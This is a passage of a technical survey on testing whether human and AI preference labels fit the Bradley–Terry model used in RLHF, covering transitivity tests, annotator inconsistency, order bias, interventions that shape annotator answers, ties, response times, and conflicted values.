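One test checks whether the log-odds for three options add up as the Bradley–Terry model requires. In the example with percentages of 60, 90 and 70, there is a gap of 1.76. With $n$ labels on each pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

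$$\sqrt{\sum_{\text{pairs}}\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}}\approx\frac{4.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

An analyst needs about 50 labels per pair for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 percent significance level. With one label per pair, the observed log-odds are infinite and can't be meaningfully summed. A cycle among single labels is weak evidence against the model, because labels that follow the model for three responses with scores of 1.5, 1 and 0 form a cycle 17 percent of the time.

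A weaker test checks whether one score per option and some increasing link function could explain the choices. For any scores, $u_A-u_B$ exceeds $u_C-u_D$ exactly when $u_A-u_C$ exceeds $u_B-u_D$. So under such a model, if people pick A over B more often than C over D, they must also pick A over C more often than B over D. When C and D are the same option, if most people prefer A to B, then A must beat C more often than B does. The example violates this condition because most people prefer A to B, but A beats C 70 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent. Detecting the violation requires confirming that most people prefer A to B, which takes about 150 labels on that pair alone when the majority is 60 percent.

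Some methods, such as the Copeland rule, work best when the majority preferences form a consistent order. The usual tests assume that such an order exists unless the data show otherwise, so passing them may only mean that there were too few labels. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that no consistent order exists until the data rule that out. If the observed preference rates for three pairs are 60, 90 and 70 percent, about 26 labels per pair are enough. The test needs the same number of labels on every pair, so 100 labels per pair for 15 options means 10,500 labels.

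When people say how much better one option is, an analyst can test whether the differences add up. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, fit scores by least squares and measure what the scores leave unexplained. If the compared pairs contain no closed loop, the scores fit the average answers perfectly, so the test cannot detect misfit. With only one answer per pair, the analyst can separate misfit from noise only if a subset of options is known to fit. In a simulation with 30 options, 10 comparisons per pair and a few inconsistent triples, the test detected the misfit 82 percent of the time, while an older method that counts cycles detected it 8 percent of the time. Finding few cycles is therefore weak evidence that a model is correct.

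### Departures in real answers

One way to get repeated comparisons is to treat all of a language model's answers as a single option, as Xing did with Chatbot Arena votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) does this with 1.8 million votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted, and votes between different models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive. The proposed explanation is that people judge near-copies by the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order. The error matters more when a lab compares a new version with the old one, because the fitted scores understate the difference between them.

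Human votes may not produce a consistent ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that among selected models on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 beat every other model more than half the time, but the win rates did not fit a total ordering. Chance can produce this pattern when some pairs have few votes.

People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators who judged 75 comparisons a second time chose the same side in 68 percent of them. That rate alone is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, in which choices are noisy. Someone who picks the better response 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will agree with their earlier answer 68 percent of the time.

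Inconsistency is a bigger problem when it depends on wording or differs systematically between people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the same annotator's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, scores for two prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of 281 cases.

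In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The annotators gave ratings rather than pairwise choices, so these figures may not carry over to comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in more widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

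Annotators may also favour whichever response they see first. If this adds 0.5 to the first response's score, always showing a new model's response first inflates its measured lead by 0.5. Randomising the order removes most of the bias. A Bradley–Terry fit then estimates true differences of 1 and 3 as 0.94 and 2.89. Showing some pairs in both orders lets developers measure the effect.

Replacing people with AI judges does not remove inconsistency. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7 percent of GPT-4o's judgments of long answers, 12.2 percent of Llama-4's and 15.3 percent of Gemini-2.5's. Noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model can produce cycles at similar rates, so these figures alone do not show that Bradley–Terry is wrong.

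Developers can also look for inconsistent labels after collecting them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checks labels against reward models and AI judges, then corrects or down-weights those that conflict. This makes the data easier to fit with one score. But if people do prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, correcting the labels to remove that cycle discards real information about their preferences.

### Influencing how people answer

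In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's answers fit the choice model, rather than changing the model to fit people. They taught every participant the rewards in the delivery-van game from Knox and colleagues' earlier experiment. They then tried to get participants to judge clips by partial return (the reward collected) or by regret (the reward lost through poor decisions).

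The first intervention displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it. Developers can do this only if they know the true reward, so it served as a proof of concept. The second trained participants to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with feedback on practice pairs. The researchers also tried this training with a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

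The table shows how often participants chose the clip that the target model ranks higher. The last column shows whether rewards learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal policies more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers.

| Intervention | Participants (influenced, control) | Target | Agreement, control | Agreement, influenced | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
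| Showing the quantity | 39, 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | 43, 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | 10, 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | 10, 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | 10, 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | 10, 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
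| Changing the question | 9, 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Changing the question | 9, 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Closer agreement between people's choices and the assumed model did not always produce a better reward. Training people to use partial return made the learned reward worse, probably because there were too few pairs with an early-ending clip to determine the constant added to every step's reward. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such clips improved the results. Conversely, the regret question improved the learned reward without significantly changing agreement.

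In a version of the game with random teleportation, changing the question did not significantly affect how well people's answers matched the intended model. A question meant to make people judge the expected outcome moved their answers towards regret instead.

The evidence for training and for changing the question is thin. Each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated each person's roughly 50 answers as independent. The researchers excluded participants who failed comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the main question experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the partial-return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the two groups may have differed in ability. The trained groups also saw a different question from the control group, so training may not explain the whole effect.

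One objection is that such interventions change people's answers without making them more truthful, and might change what people value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change only how people use their reward function to choose, not the reward function itself. They also considered whether the interventions taught participants more about the game's rewards. If so, they argue, the influenced answers should have fitted both models best, but each group's answers fitted its own target model best.

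This reply is persuasive for a game where researchers assign the rewards. It is less persuasive when annotators judge harm or fairness, because nobody can check whether their values stayed the same. If people form a judgment only when asked, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue they often do, the wording may help create the preference it is supposed to measure. Even in the game, people trained to use partial return rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret.

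Annotators can still give useful labels by following a rule they disagree with. If the algorithm does its own planning, it needs a measure of what each step is worth on its own, and an annotator who adds a bonus for future prospects can distort that measure. But the rule must exclude only what the algorithm will account for itself. Telling annotators to ignore long-term effects would be harmful if the reward model never accounts for them elsewhere.

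### Ties, strength and response time

Giving raters more response options can show why a choice was difficult. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons on Chatbot Arena: "A is better", "B is better", "tie", and "both are bad". The last button adds information about absolute quality, which ordinary comparisons cannot provide.

Extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties date from the 1960s. In one simple version, people choose an option only if its lead, after noise, exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

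$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j-\theta),\qquad P(j\succ i)=\sigma(r_j-r_i-\theta),$$

and otherwise report a tie. With $\theta=0.5$, counting ties as half-wins and fitting the ordinary model turns true differences of 1 and 2 into 0.94 and 1.91. Dropping ties turns them into 1.23 and 2.38. Both methods roughly preserve the two-to-one ratio, so they do little harm if everyone uses the same threshold for every pair. "Cannot compare" is different, because it does not imply that the options are about equally good. Christiano and colleagues dropped such answers, and so did Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

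Asking people how strongly they prefer a response helps distinguish close pairs from clear ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response again 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". If the first and second choices were independent, these rates would correspond to reward differences of about 1.7 and 0.9. But with only 75 comparisons, the gap between the two rates could be due to chance.

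Response time could help estimate the difference in reward for pairs that people nearly always decide the same way. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. If the evidence accumulates in proportion to the difference in reward, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Doubling the difference from 3 to 6 then raises the better option's chance of being chosen only from 95.3 to 99.8 percent, but cuts the average decision time by 45 percent. When people compare long texts, differences in reading time could easily hide this effect.

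### When one person's values conflict

A forced choice can hide conflict between a person's priorities. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model someone with several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family members. The weighted priorities that favour one option add up to $s^+$, and those that favour the other add up to $s^-$. The person is indifferent if $s^++s^-$ is below a threshold. Otherwise, they are conflicted if the difference between the totals is small relative to their sum.

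Suppose a person must choose whether a runaway trolley hits their mother or 1,000 strangers, and the total rewards are 0.50 and 0.45. In another case, the choice is between a plastic bag and an old sandwich, and the totals are 0.05 and 0. The difference is 0.05 both times, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same nearly even choice. But the person is torn in the first case and indifferent in the second. Someone who is torn might always put family first, and fitting the model to those answers would give a large difference in reward. They might also answer at random, which would look like indifference.

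*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cycles in language models' choices. A model may switch between several internally consistent orderings, and its answers form a cycle only when researchers combine them.

Some priorities apply only across a set of decisions, not to single cases. Suppose a person wants a food bank to divide its deliveries fairly between two equally needy neighbourhoods. When asked where one delivery should go, they have no reason to prefer either neighbourhood. A reward fitted to their answers scores both the same, so a policy that always serves one neighbourhood scores as well as one that alternates. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind cannot be detected from comparisons of single cases, even by an analyst who knows that they might exist.

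In Flanigan and Si's simulations, forcing conflicted people to choose caused large learning losses by some measures and modest ones by others. Letting people report indecision substantially reduced the number of questions needed, even when the reports didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. This result assumes that people report indecision accurately and don't use it to avoid hard questions. Reports of indecision cannot reveal people's priorities about the whole set of decisions, so Flanigan and Si also propose asking people to describe those priorities directly and using the descriptions to interpret their comparisons.
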